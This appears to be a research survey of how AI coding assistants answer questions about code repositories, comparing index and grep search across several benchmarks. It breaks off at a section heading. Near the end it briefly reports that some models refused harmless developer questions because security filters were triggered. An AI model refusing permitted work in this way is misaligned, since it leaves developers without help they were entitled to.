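A large repository does not fit in a model's context window. At roughly ten tokens per line, SymPy, a mathematics library with 779,000 lines, would take nearly 8 million tokens, far more than a window of one million. The Python library Requests, with about 11,000 lines, would take only 112,000 tokens, which would fit. *Deep Agentic Search for Repository-Level Code Question Answering* (Rafiei Oskooei, Ilci and colleagues, 2026) uses a price of $0.50 per million input tokens for the model Gemini 3 Flash. At that price, reading all of Requests would cost about 6 cents per question, while the paper's cheaper agent cost an average of 16 cents per question with the same model.

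When a prompt contains a lot of code, the model typically fails by overlooking a relevant line. Rafiei Oskooei and colleagues cite several studies in which accuracy fell as prompts included more irrelevant text. In code translation, for example, results were best with a few examples in the prompt and worse with many more. Neither of the two main benchmarks of repository questions, SWE-QA and SWE-QA-Pro, tested prompts containing a whole repository, so their results don't establish at what repository size searching works better than including all the code.

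### Indexed search and agents on SWE-QA

SWE-QA contains 720 questions about 15 open-source Python repositories. Peng and colleagues extracted more than 127,000 questions from GitHub discussions and sorted them into 12 kinds. They turned these into templates, from which a model wrote specific questions about each repository. Another model drafted reference answers from retrieved code, and experienced developers checked and revised them. The average question involves about nine functions in three files, and 78% of the questions need information from more than one file.

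A model judge, a language model that scores answers in place of a person, compared each answer with the reference. It gave up to 20 points each for correctness, completeness, relevance, clarity and reasoning, so a score of 70 doesn't mean 70% of the answers were right. The table shows average scores for two indexed pipelines and two coding agents, SWE-agent and OpenHands.

| Model | No code | Function chunks | 500-line windows | SWE-agent | OpenHands |
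|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 50.8 | 63.4 | 64.9 | 57.4 | 65.9 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 54.6 | 63.0 | 65.4 | 64.0 | 68.6 |
| Kimi K2 | 51.5 | 60.1 | 62.4 | 67.7 | 66.2 |
| GLM-4.6 | 56.6 | 57.5 | 60.7 | 69.9 | 70.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.7 | 60.0 | 65.7 | 63.8 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 61.4 | 66.6 | 66.8 | 69.2 | 70.8 |

Models answered better with any form of access to the code than with none. OpenHands beat the better pipeline with five models and tied with it on Gemini 2.5 Pro. SWE-agent trailed that pipeline with Gemini 2.5 Pro, the large Qwen model and, by more than 7 points, the smallest model. Peng and colleagues suggest that smaller models are worse at planning and using tools, but this can't fully explain why SWE-agent trailed with the other two. They limited both agents to ten steps per question, which may have cut some searches short.

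The agents OpenHands and SWE-agent read an average of 87,000 and 126,000 tokens per question, about 14 and 20 times as many as the window pipeline. The extra reading may have helped more than the model judge's scores suggest. Three software engineers also rated the answers from GPT-5.1, without knowing which method had produced them. They gave OpenHands 82.3 and the window pipeline 73.6, about twice the gap in the model judge's scores.

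Even the best combination, GPT-5.1 with OpenHands, missed important code. When asked how the documentation tool Sphinx validates glossary terms, it described the general mechanism but left out the `_NodeUpdater` class and `compare_references()`, which do the detailed work.

One way to reduce such misses is to explore several paths. In Peng, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *DeepRepoQA*, the search forms a tree in which each branch is a different next step, such as looking up a function or searching by meaning. After each step, a model scores how useful the result was. The system then picks the branch with the highest value of

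Q + c × √(ln N / n)

where Q is the branch's average score, n is the number of times the system has tried it, N is the number of visits to the point where it branches off, and c controls how much the system explores. Suppose c is 20 and N is 5. A branch with an average of 80 after four tries gets 92.7, and one with an average of 70 after a single try gets 95.4, so the system goes back to the less explored branch. This method beat SWE-agent by up to 7.08 points on SWE-QA.

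Rafiei Oskooei and colleagues compared two kinds of agent on the same 720 questions. One could search an embedding index, list the repository's structure and open files. The other had no index and could hand its searches to a sub-agent, a second copy of the model that works in its own context and returns only a summary. Answers passed if a model judge gave them at least 70 out of 100. The index agent passed on 65.2% of questions, at a cost of $0.32 per passing answer, and the sub-agent design passed on 46.2%, at $0.74.

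The index agent came out ahead with all four models, but the size of its lead varied widely. It was 5.6 to 10.6 percentage points with three of them and 49.6 with Gemini 3 Flash. The two designs also failed differently:

- In 54% of the index agent's failures, it never found the right file, despite an average of 12.6 tool calls. In another 17%, it opened the right file and misread it.
- In 42% of the other design's failures, the handover between the main agent and the sub-agent broke down. In 91% of these cases, the developer would still have received a fluent, confident answer.

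The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against one way of delegating searches than against grep itself, because a single agent that ran its own grep searches would have no handover that could fail. The test also used fixed copies of the repositories, so the index was never out of date.

### SWE-QA-Pro and the problem of memorised answers

GPT-5.1 scored 61.4 on SWE-QA without seeing any code, only 9 points below its best result. The benchmark's repositories are well known, so a model may have memorized much of what it needs. *SWE-QA-Pro* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) makes answering from memory harder, with 260 questions about 26 less-known Python repositories.

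The researchers first had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answer every candidate question several times closed-book, meaning without access to the repository. To put the three models on a common scale, they took each model's score on a question, subtracted its average score over all questions, and divided by the standard deviation. They then averaged the results across models and removed the questions that models answered well from memory.

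A model judge scored answers to the remaining questions out of 50, with up to 10 points for correctness. The agent in this test searched and read the repository directly, without a prepared index.

| Model | Total, closed-book | Total, agent | Correctness, closed-book | Correctness, agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 27.7 | 40.7 | 3.3 | 7.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.5 | 39.5 | 2.5 | 7.1 |
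| DeepSeek V3.2 | 27.6 | 38.7 | 3.2 | 6.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 28.7 | 38.5 | 3.4 | 6.9 |
| GPT-4o | 26.6 | 33.1 | 3.1 | 5.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.6 | 30.0 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 24.3 | 23.7 | 2.3 | 2.8 |

The total scores understate the benefit of retrieval because they include relevance and clarity, which were high even without it. Closed-book answers from Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 8.7 out of 10 for relevance and 8.1 for clarity, but only 3.3 for correctness.

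The filtering exaggerates the gap for the three models used in it, because the researchers kept questions that those models had done badly on. But GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3.2, which were not used in the filtering, still gained about 10 and 11 points.

With access to the tools, Llama 3.3 70B gained little in correctness and lost points overall, which Lyu and colleagues attribute to weak use of the tools. They also trained Qwen3-8B on examples of successful searches and then rewarded it for good answers. Its score as an agent rose from 30.0 to 35.4, while its closed-book score fell from 26.6 to 24.3, so the training evidently improved its searching rather than its knowledge of the repositories.

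Questions about reasons were the easiest kind in SWE-QA but among the hardest in SWE-QA-Pro, where models did best on questions about locating code. The filter may explain the difference, since a model is more likely to remember the reasons for a famous design than those for an obscure one. SWE-QA-Pro did not test an indexed pipeline, so it shows that reading the code helps, but not whether agents locate the relevant code better than an index would.

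### Adding an index to a coding agent

Studies that compare whole systems change many things at once. In *Code Isn't Memory*, Bhola, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of a code index by switching it on and off inside one agent, SuperCoder, which their company develops. The index combined embeddings, BM25 and a graph of function calls. The agent used it through two extra tools, one for searching and one for listing a function's callers and callees. The model, Claude Opus 4.7, and everything else stayed the same.

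The tasks were 91 software repairs in Go, Java and Python, each attempted three times. A repair counted as solved if it passed the project's tests. The researchers also ran OpenCode, a separate agent that relies on grep. They measured how often the first five files an agent itself targeted included at least one that needed changing. Files that appeared only in the index's results did not count toward the five.

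| Measure | SuperCoder with index | SuperCoder without index | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed file among first five | 84.5% | 44.3% | 75.3% |
| Tasks solved | 50.4% | 41.9% | 45.3% |
| Average cost per task | $1.15 | $1.19 | $1.32 |
| Average number of turns | 28.3 | 36.2 | 36.0 |

In SuperCoder, the index greatly improved the search for files and raised the share of tasks solved by a smaller but statistically significant amount (p = 0.003), without raising the cost. It helped the search most when a repair involved three or more files, where the agent succeeded in finding files 91.3% of the time with the index and 44.9% without it.

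The comparison with OpenCode is less favourable to the index. SuperCoder with its index did better than OpenCode at finding files and solving tasks, but both differences could be due to chance (p = 0.080 and 0.087). Without its index, SuperCoder was much worse than OpenCode at finding files, although both could use grep. SuperCoder may be poor at searching without the tools it was designed to use. If so, comparing SuperCoder with and without its index overstates what an index would add to a good grep-based agent.

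These tasks were repairs, so the results apply only in part to answering questions. With the index, SuperCoder found a needed file nearly twice as often, but the share of tasks it solved rose by only about a fifth, which shows a gap between finding code and using it.

### How current assistants search

The companies that make coding assistants disagree about whether to index code. Anthropic's Claude Code has no index. According to Anthropic, it moves through the files as an engineer would, using grep and following references. The company argues that an index in a busy project can be hours or weeks out of date and may return, without warning, a function that developers have since renamed. The seriousness of this problem depends on how the index is updated. Cursor's index processed changed files every five minutes, and SuperCoder re-indexes only the parts that changed. Anthropic concedes that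 its approach needs a good starting point, and that a vague search across a billion lines would fill the context before the work began.

Cursor's earlier documentation described an agent that used embeddings for questions about concepts and grep for exact names. The company reported that this combination answered questions about codebases 12.5% more accurately than grep alone, with the largest gains in projects of more than 1,000 files. By the summer of 2026, however, it was phasing out the embedding index. In reply to *Delete index button disappeared*, a bug report about a version from 23 July 2026, Cursor staff confirmed that they had removed the index controls on purpose.

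In *What do you think about Cursor removing the codebase indexing settings?*, Alphayellowcat asked about the change, and Cursor's staff replied that newer models had become so good with grep that embedding search no longer helped meaningfully. Cursor still keeps an index on the developer's machine, but only to speed up text searches. Another user objected that embeddings had helped developers find code without knowing its name, such as the class that handles shipping updates, `ShippedProcessor`. The staff replied that the agent now tries several likely words at once.

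They published no figures in that discussion, and outside evidence is mixed. *Is Grep All You Need?* (2026) found that agents answered more accurately with grep than with embeddings, but it tested searches of old chat conversations, which contain the names and dates that a question is likely to repeat. The small difference between SuperCoder and OpenCode fits Cursor's explanation. The results of Rafiei Oskooei and colleagues fit it less well, since the index's advantage was largest with Gemini 3 Flash, the newest of the three Gemini models they tested.

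Other companies have kept or added embeddings. partiaga's *Semantic Code Search* (2026) explains that GitLab's assistant turns a question into a vector and retrieves the nearest chunks. Snowflake's *Semantic code search* describes a tool with keyword, embedding and hybrid modes. In March 2026, GitHub gave its Copilot coding agent an embedding search for cases where the agent does not know the exact name to search for. GitHub reports in *Copilot coding agent works faster with semantic code search* (2026) that the agent finished tasks 2% faster, with no change in quality.

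## How often are answers wrong with and without access to the code?

The most direct count of answers containing something false comes from RubberDuckBench, which Mohammed and colleagues published in January 2026. On average, the 20 models they tested gave fabricated answers to 58.3% of its questions. The benchmark has only 15 questions, and all the models date from 2025 or earlier. The total scores on SWE-QA and SWE-QA-Pro can't be used to count false answers because they mix correctness with qualities such as clarity.

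### Fabrication in answers to code-review questions

Mohammed and colleagues took the questions from pull requests, where developers propose changes to a project and others comment on particular lines. In samples of 100 comments per language, 23% of those on Java, 35% on C++ and 49% on Python required reasoning about the code. The rest suggested small edits or discussed what the program ought to do. Claude Opus 4.1 picked out suitable comments and reworded them as questions. Three of the researchers had to agree on each question, and the team kept the first five for each language.

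Each rubric took an average of 12 person-hours, and the researchers also wrote small programs to demonstrate the right answers. The rubric for the C++ question about two ways of reading a table entry also covers missing entries. If an entry is missing, one way raises an error, while the other silently adds it. A warning about missing entries would be good advice for many C++ programs, but this project's code never looks one up. An answer that leaves this out loses one point, and one that presents missing entries as an important concern loses two.

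The models earned 60.2% of the points on average, with scores ranging from 48.7% for Mistral Large to 69.3% for Grok 4. Many of these points were partial credit. No model answered more than two of the 15 questions perfectly in all three attempts.

Some models fabricated less because their answers included less. Grok 4 fabricated on the fewest questions, six. DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3 and Llama 3.3 70B followed with seven each, but they lost most of their points for omissions. OpenAI's o3 fabricated on ten questions and still had the fifth-highest score. Even Qwen3 Coder, which lost more points to fabrication than any other model, lost many to omissions. Fabrication accounted for only 17.8 of the roughly 50 points it lost out of 100.

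The 58.3% is a share of questions, so one false detail in a long answer counts as much as a wholly invented explanation. Each question moves a model's rate by 6.7 percentage points, which makes comparisons between models imprecise. For example, the gap between Grok 4's 40% and o3's 67% is four questions.

It is less clear how much code the models were given. The benchmark links each question to a line in a particular version of a project, and its scripts download that version, but the paper does not report how much of it went into the prompt and mentions no search tools. The cost suggests that the models received an excerpt at most. Mohammed and colleagues put the cost of GPT-5 at $0.03 per query, which would pay for no more than 24,000 input tokens at the model's list price of $1.25 per million. Requests, one of the projects, would take about 112,000. The 58.3% therefore probably applies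 to models that were given some relevant code but could not look up the rest.

The models scored lower on questions about how a project's own code behaves (55.0%) than on questions about how libraries behave (63.7%). This is consistent with the models remembering popular libraries better than individual projects. Differences between programming languages don't explain the gap, because the models scored lowest on Python, which accounts for three of the five library questions but only one of the four project questions. With so few questions, however, one or two unusually hard ones could have produced the gap.

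### The same questions with and without the repository

Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Code-QA-Bench*, ran the comparison that RubberDuckBench lacks. They put the same questions to the same four models under three conditions:

- Closed-book: the model sees only the question.
- Code only: the model can explore the repository, but the researchers have removed all comments, documentation files and docstrings, which are descriptions that Python programmers write inside functions and classes.
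- Documented: the model can explore the full repository.

In the last two conditions, the model works as a coding agent. It can list directories, read files and search the text for up to 60 turns.

The 528 main questions cover ten well-known Python repositories. The researchers generated them automatically, starting from the answers:

1. Software selects a passage of documentation to serve as the topic.
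2. Claude Opus 4.6 explores the code around that topic and writes a reference answer, citing at least three facts that it found in the code.
3. A model checks the answer against the documentation. A second check deletes or rewrites any claim that a reader could not confirm from the code alone.
4. The agent writes a short question that fits the answer, together with a rubric of key points.

GPT-5.4 then judged each model's answers, giving up to 5 points each for accuracy, completeness and specificity. Specificity means referring to particular files, functions or classes. The final score is the total divided by 15.

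| Model | Closed-book | Code only | Documented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.560 | 0.891 | 0.918 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.442 | 0.892 | 0.899 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.514 | 0.873 | 0.882 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.482 | 0.772 | 0.755 |
| Average | 0.500 | 0.857 | 0.864 |

Access to the code raised the average score by 0.357. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the lowest score without the repository and the highest with code only, so how well a model answers questions about famous projects from training alone is a poor guide to how well it answers them with the code.

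Documentation added less than 0.01 on the main questions, which Zhang and colleagues had designed to be answerable without it. It slightly lowered Gemini's score, and they suggest that the agent spent some of its turns on documents that did not help. The researchers also wrote 100 questions from documentation alone. On these, the average rose from 0.629 closed-book to 0.860 with code and 0.931 with documentation as well. The 0.23 gain from access to code reported in the paper's abstract comes from this smaller set.

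Questions about why developers designed something a certain way had the highest closed-book score of the four question types (0.536) and the lowest score with code only (0.837). This supports the suggestion that such questions were easy in SWE-QA because models remembered the reasons behind famous designs.

The scores with code are probably higher than they would be for developers' own questions, because an agent with the same three tools had already found an answer to every question in the main set. The stripped code also kept its identifiers, and a descriptive name can reveal what a function does. Zhang and colleagues propose replacing the names with meaningless ones to measure this effect, but they have not yet done so. The results don't show how the models would do on a function like `fetch`, whose name and parameters can mislead.

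### Detailed answers are not always accurate

Separate scores for accuracy and specificity show how models answer when they cannot see the code. Zhang and colleagues report these scores only for the 100 questions that depend on documentation. The table gives the four models' average score on each five-point scale.

| Condition | Accuracy | Specificity | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | 2.9 | 3.7 | 0.8 |
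| Code only | 4.2 | 4.9 | 0.7 |
| Documented | 4.6 | 4.9 | 0.3 |

Without the repository, the models still named particular files and functions, but their factual claims were less reliable than the detail suggested. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the largest gap, scoring 3.5 for specificity and 2.4 for accuracy. A detailed answer therefore doesn't show that a model has read the code.

An answer can score higher on specificity by naming code that does not exist. The judge's instructions cover whether the answer refers to specific files and functions, but not whether they exist. The judge sees the reference answer but not the repository. An answer about `fetch` that mentioned the nonexistent `RetryPolicy` class could therefore gain points for specificity. It would lose points for accuracy only if the judge treated the class as probably invented, perhaps because the reference answer described the code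 differently.

A smaller difference between specificity and accuracy remained when the models could read the code. It shrank for three models but grew from 0.3 to 0.7 for Gemini, whose specificity improved more than its accuracy. Part of the difference comes from the choice of questions, because a full answer needed documentation that the code-only condition withheld. Specificity was also close to its maximum of 5, so the difference mostly reflects how far accuracy fell short of a perfect score. Accuracy still averaged 4.6 when the full repository was available.

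Scoring only accuracy and completeness, without specificity, lowers both averages but leaves the gain from code access at 0.23. The average for these 100 questions is then 0.57 closed-book and 0.80 with code.

A more serious weakness is that GPT-5.4 was the only judge, and Zhang and colleagues did not compare its scores with those of people or other models. No person checked the questions or reference answers either. The automatic fact check passed 38.4% of the reference answers and found minor discrepancies in the other 61.6%, but the researchers kept those answers.

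An error in a reference answer would affect all three conditions, so it should distort the comparison between them less than it distorts the scores themselves. A judge that scored detailed answers as more accurate than they were would be a bigger problem, because answers written with access to the code contain more detail. This bias could hardly explain all of the 0.357 gain, but it could explain part of it. The scores may also favour Claude Opus 4.6, which wrote the reference answers and was one of the models tested, although DeepSeek-V4-Pro did just as well with code only.

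### Pass rates for agents that can run commands

An average score of 0.857 is not the share of answers that were right. Other benchmarks mark each whole answer as passed or failed. *RepoEviAgent* (Hu, November 2026) introduced RepoEviQA, a set of 334 tasks from 168 repositories in Python, TypeScript, Go, C and C++. Agents wrote the questions, reference answers and rubrics after exploring the projects and, where necessary, running them. An automatic check filtered 28,467 candidates, and people reviewed the final selection.

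Each tested model used a shell, a command line that let it search files and run programs. Claude Opus 4.6 judged the answers. An answer passed only if it met every essential item in its rubric, which also listed false statements the answer must not contain. GLM-5.3 passed 76.3% of the tasks, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash 62.9%, GLM-5.3-Flash 52.4%, GPT-5.5 51.5% and Gemini 3.8 Flash 24.9%.

Pass rates vary widely by category. Dividing the number of completed tasks by the pass rate gives the number of tasks in each category. Hu reports that GLM-5.3 completed eight error-handling tasks, a pass rate of 61.5%, so that category must have 13 tasks. The model also completed five tasks on concurrency (code that carries out several activities at once), a pass rate of 62.5%, so that category must have eight. The same calculation works for the other six categories, and the eight totals add up to 334.

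| Category | Tasks | Average of five models | GLM-5.3 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| API and library integration | 60 | 63.0% | 80.0% | 70.0% |
| Getting to know a codebase | 57 | 58.2% | 75.4% | 50.9% |
| Diagnosing the cause of a fault | 44 | 57.3% | 81.8% | 52.3% |
| Security | 62 | 55.2% | 79.0% | 59.7% |
| Architecture and design | 78 | 49.0% | 73.1% | 46.2% |
| Data models and state | 12 | 41.7% | 75.0% | 33.3% |
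| Error handling | 13 | 32.3% | 61.5% | 7.7% |
| Concurrency | 8 | 15.0% | 62.5% | 0.0% |

The 32.3% average for error handling comes from 21 passes in 65 attempts. The 15.0% for concurrency comes from six passes in 40 attempts, five of them by GLM-5.3. These samples are small, so the rates are very uncertain. For GLM-5.3's five passes in eight attempts, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 31% to 86%.

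All five models did worse in these two categories than overall, which suggests that these categories are harder. But the models all attempted the same 21 tasks, so a few badly written or unusually hard ones would have lowered every model's result. If the pattern holds, it matters for questions about error handling, like the one about `fetch`.

The ranking may also favor DeepSeek and GLM models, which took the first two places. Hu used DeepSeek V4 Flash to screen pull requests for the benchmark and GLM-5.3 to rate them. Neither was used to assess the finished questions, so any advantage may be small.

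### A failed answer may contain nothing false

GPT-5.5 failed 48.5% of the RepoEviQA tasks. An answer can fail because it leaves out one essential point, and Hu does not report how many failures were omissions, so the failure rate does not show how often the model fabricated something.

*SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) includes 124 questions that professional software engineers wrote about codebases, along with separate tasks in test writing and refactoring (restructuring code without changing its behaviour). The questions, known as SWE-Atlas QnA, often require an agent to run the software and report what happens. As in RepoEviQA, an answer must satisfy every item in its rubric.

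One question concerns SimpleLogin, a service that forwards email, and asks why replies sometimes reach the wrong user. GPT-5.4 did most of what the rubric required:

1. It started the application's database and created two contacts with the same reply address.
2. It sent four test replies and recorded which contact, user and mailbox the software chose each time.
3. It showed that a reply could go to a different user after one of the contacts was deleted.

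The rubric also required a test in which no contact matched the address. GPT-5.4 did not run one, so its answer failed. Gemini 3.1 Pro only read the code and met a third of the rubric. The pass rate counts both answers equally as failures.

The researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 sort the rubric items that the strongest models failed by the reason for failure. GPT models failed mainly because their answers had missing or incomplete information. In 46% of the items that Claude models failed, the answer lacked evidence from running the program, because the models explained the code when the question was about observed behaviour. An answer can fail in either of these ways without making a false claim.

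Requiring answers to meet every rubric item also means that small shortcomings can greatly lower the pass rate. Suppose a rubric has ten items, and an answer has a 95% chance of meeting each one independently. Its chance of meeting all ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Real rubric items are not independent, but one of Hu's results shows a similar effect. After further training on successful answers, Qwen3.5-27B averaged a rubric score of 0.928 on 60 SWE-Atlas questions but passed only 53.3% of them. Before the training, it averaged 0.666 and passed 18.3%.

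The training also doubled the length of the model's answers, from about 7,700 to 15,800 characters, which fits the idea that it had often failed by leaving things out. However, longer answers do not always pass more often. On RepoEviQA, GLM-5.3-Flash's answers were about 1.7 times as long as GLM-5.3's, but its pass rate was 24 percentage points lower.

An answer can also pass despite a fabricated claim. Suppose a rubric for the `fetch` question requires an answer to state that `fetch` retries only on timeouts and that the sync job tries again after a refused connection. An answer with both facts would pass even if it falsely added that `fetch` logs each failure, unless the rubric ruled out that claim, and a rubric's author can't anticipate every false claim. The share of answers with fabricated claims can therefore be higher or lower than the share that fail.

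A single pass also doesn't show that a model will answer correctly next time. Across all three kinds of SWE Atlas task, Claude Opus 4.7 passed 41.9% of its attempts but passed all three attempts on only 29.2% of tasks. Raghavendra and colleagues don't give this figure for the codebase questions alone.

### How reliable are model judges?

Scoring answers by hand is slow and expensive. For RubberDuckBench, three researchers independently scored 900 answers (20 models each answered 15 questions three times). Most larger benchmarks use a model as the judge instead, so their results depend on how well that model applies the rubric.

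Mohammed and colleagues tested a model judge and decided against using it. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which compares the differences between answers with the disagreement between scorers and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. The three researchers reached 0.991, compared with 0.709 with a model judge, and some of the model's scores were off by more than 20%. The researchers came from the team that wrote the rubrics, so people without that experience might not agree as closely.

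Raghavendra and colleagues had more success. In their rubrics, each item is a yes-or-no question about one fact. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for matches that would occur by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The researchers chose Claude Opus 4.5 as their judge because it agreed with human scorers more closely than GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro did on 200 rubric items from the three kinds of task. Its kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.88, compared with 0.84 for GPT-5 and 0.78 for Gemini 3 Pro. For example, if two scorers agree on 94% of items and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is (0.94 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.88.

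The figures aren't directly comparable, because kappa and the intraclass correlation are different measures and the two teams tested judges on different answers. The form of the rubrics is still a plausible reason for the better result, since deciding whether an answer states one fact is easier than deciding how many points to deduct for something it implies. The judge in Code-QA-Bench may have had the harder task because it had to rate each answer's overall accuracy from 0 to 5.

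Model judges can be very consistent without being right, so repeating a judgement with the same model reveals little about its accuracy. When Claude Opus 4.5 scored the same 30 answers five times, it gave the same verdict every time on 99.2% of 510 rubric items. Different judges agreed less, so their scores are not interchangeable. In a comparison of three newer models on 1,306 verdicts, pairwise kappa ranged from 0.74 to 0.84. Claude Opus 4.6, the judge in RepoEviQA, agreed less with each of the other two than they did with each other. That doesn't show which judge was right, and Hu does not report a comparison with human scorers.

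All-or-nothing scoring magnifies a judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly rejects 3% of satisfied items and its mistakes are independent, it will fail about 26% of answers that satisfy all ten items in a rubric. It will fail fewer of these answers if its mistakes tend to cluster in the same few.

### Results for newer models

The table shows a selection of the most recent results, which come from Scale Labs' *SWE Atlas* leaderboard for the 124 codebase questions. Codex is OpenAI's counterpart to Claude Code, and mini-SWE-agent is a simple agent that works only through a shell.

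| Model | Agent | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Code | 63.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Code | 60.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Codex | 59.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Code | 57.3% |
| GLM 5.2 | mini-SWE-agent | 48.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | mini-SWE-agent | 47.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 45.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | Codex | 40.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Code | 40.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | mini-SWE-agent | 8.2% |

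Each result has a margin of error of up to about 5 percentage points, so the order of the top four is uncertain. The improvement over earlier models is much clearer. When Raghavendra and colleagues published their paper in May 2026, GPT-5.4 had the best result on these questions, at 40.8%.

Some of the remaining failures are refusals. Scale Labs found that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol often declined to answer because harmless questions had triggered their security filters. It scored these refusals as zero because they would not help a developer, so they lowered both models' pass rates without adding false claims. The leaderboard marks Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra with the same asterisk as these two models.

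Rankings also change from one benchmark to another. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.5 have similar results on SWE-Atlas QnA, but GPT-5.5 passed more than twice as many tasks as Gemini on RepoEviQA. GPT-5.5 used Codex in the first test and mini-SWE-agent in the second, which would tend to narrow its lead in the second. The different questions and judges could both have contributed to the change.

None of the four benchmarks has published results for Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4. Mohammed and colleagues still list only the original 20 models on their leaderboard, so there is no comparable count of fabricated answers for any model released in 2026. No one has run the three conditions of Code-QA-Bench on models newer than the four in the original study.

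## When does retrieved code fail to prevent a fabricated answer?

An assistant can retrieve real code and still give a false answer. The search may miss a file, return distracting code or find nothing useful. The model may rely on what it learned in training instead of the retrieved text, and that text may itself be outdated or wrong.

### A needed second file is missing

An assistant that retrieves `net/fetch.py` but not `jobs/sync.py` may answer that nothing in the example project retries a refused connection. It has read `fetch` correctly, but "nothing" also covers files it has not opened.

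*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines context as sufficient if it contains everything needed for a definitive answer, and insufficient if it is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory. `net/fetch.py` is sufficient to answer whether `fetch` retries refused connections, but not whether the project does. The file is highly relevant to both questions, so a relevance score cannot distinguish the two cases.

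Checking for sufficiency is harder with code than this example suggests. Nothing in `net/fetch.py` mentions the function's callers, so a model that sees only this file has no sign that a second loop exists. It has to work out from the question that callers might matter.

*Beyond Code Snippets* (Alebachew, Vaishampayan and colleagues, 2026) compared searching for similar files with searching the connections between pieces of code. It introduced StackRepoQA, a set of 1,318 Stack Overflow questions about 134 open-source Java projects. The reference answer to each question is the one the asker accepted. The researchers matched questions to projects by searching for the project's name. An experienced Java developer found that 249 of the questions had nothing to do with the matched project, and the researchers kept these as controls.

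They tested 482 of the questions on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Both models date from 2024, so the results describe an earlier generation. One search agent retrieved the five files or fragments closest in meaning to the question. Another queried a graph showing which classes and methods contain, call, extend or use one another. Language models scored the answers from 1 to 10.

When told to ignore its memory, Claude scored 5.66 with the file search and 6.12 with the graph (p < 0.0002). It scored 6.11 with both, so adding the file search to the graph didn't improve the score. The graph may have helped by showing connections between files, but many of the questions may have needed only one file. It could also have helped by leading the model to the right method within a single file.

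Readers may not notice when evidence is missing. *RepoProbe* (2026) is a benchmark of questions from GitHub discussions whose answers require evidence from several files. It attributes a substantial fraction of failures to fluent explanations supported by too little evidence.

The assistant can avoid the false "nothing" by searching for callers, subclasses and configuration before it makes a general claim, or by limiting the claim to what it has read. For example, it can say "`fetch` does not retry refused connections, and I have not checked the code that calls it", which is true even if the assistant never finds the sync job.

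### Irrelevant code distracts the model

Everything in the context can influence the model's next token, even if it is irrelevant to the question. Suppose the example project also had an `upload` function that retried on every network error. A search for code about retrying could return both functions, and the model might attribute the behaviour of `upload` to `fetch`.

The mismatched questions in StackRepoQA give some evidence of this effect, because the code retrieved for them was about the wrong project. Retrieval lowered Claude's average score on these questions from 7.5 to 6.2 and GPT-4o's from 7.1 to 4.2. On questions that were about the project, Claude's score rose slightly but GPT-4o's fell from 6.9 to 5.2, so irrelevant code cannot be the only reason GPT-4o did worse with retrieval.

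Jain, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024), in *On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation*, ran a more controlled test with CloudAPIBench. Each of its 622 tasks requires a model to complete a call to an Amazon or Microsoft cloud service. A call is valid if its arguments fit the interface's definition. The researchers classed an interface as rare if it appeared 10 times or fewer in The Stack v2, a large public collection of code used for training, and as common if it appeared more than 100 times.

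They also controlled search quality. In the main experiment, the model received documentation for one interface, and half the time it was the right one. The table shows the share of GPT-4o's calls that were valid.

| Interface | No documentation | Always retrieve | Retrieve when needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 93.7% | 54.6% | 94.2% |
| In between | 78.7% | 53.3% | 82.0% |
| Rare | 38.6% | 47.9% | 55.4% |
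| All | 66.4% | 51.5% | 74.6% |

Always retrieving documentation helped GPT-4o with rare interfaces, which it handled poorly on its own, but made it much worse on common ones. GPT-4o usually produced the right call for common interfaces without help, and made errors when the search returned the wrong documentation. Four other models showed the same pattern, gaining 12 to 34 percentage points on rare interfaces and losing 18 to 26 on common ones. In a separate test of StarCoder2-3B, a small model, documentation stopped hurting results on common interfaces only when the search was right more than 80% of the time.

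The prompt told the models to use the documentation as a reference, which may have made them more likely to follow the wrong page. All the models also date from 2024 or earlier. The more recent Code-QA-Bench found a much smaller effect, with documentation slightly lowering the score of one of four models.

Jain and colleagues' remedy is to retrieve documentation only when the model seems to need it:

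1. The model writes the call from memory.
2. Software looks up the interface's name in an index of real ones. If the name is missing, the software retrieves documentation.
3. If the name exists, the software checks the model's confidence, which is the lowest probability that the model gave to any token in the name. It retrieves documentation if this is below 0.8.
4. If the software has retrieved anything, the model writes the call again.

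The method uses the lowest token probability in a name because a single uncertain token can make the whole name wrong. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.60, the average is 0.85, which would pass. The lowest is 0.60, so the software retrieves documentation. With GPT-4o, it retrieved documentation for 3.4% of the common interfaces and 50.6% of the rare ones.

This approach suits questions about public libraries, where the model's memory is often a good fallback. It is less suitable for a private repository, where a common name such as `fetch` can make a model confident about code it has never seen. For private code, filtering the search results makes more sense than skipping the search. *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) recommends re-ranking the retrieved passages or retrieving more when the first ones are insufficient.

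### Model memory overrides the text

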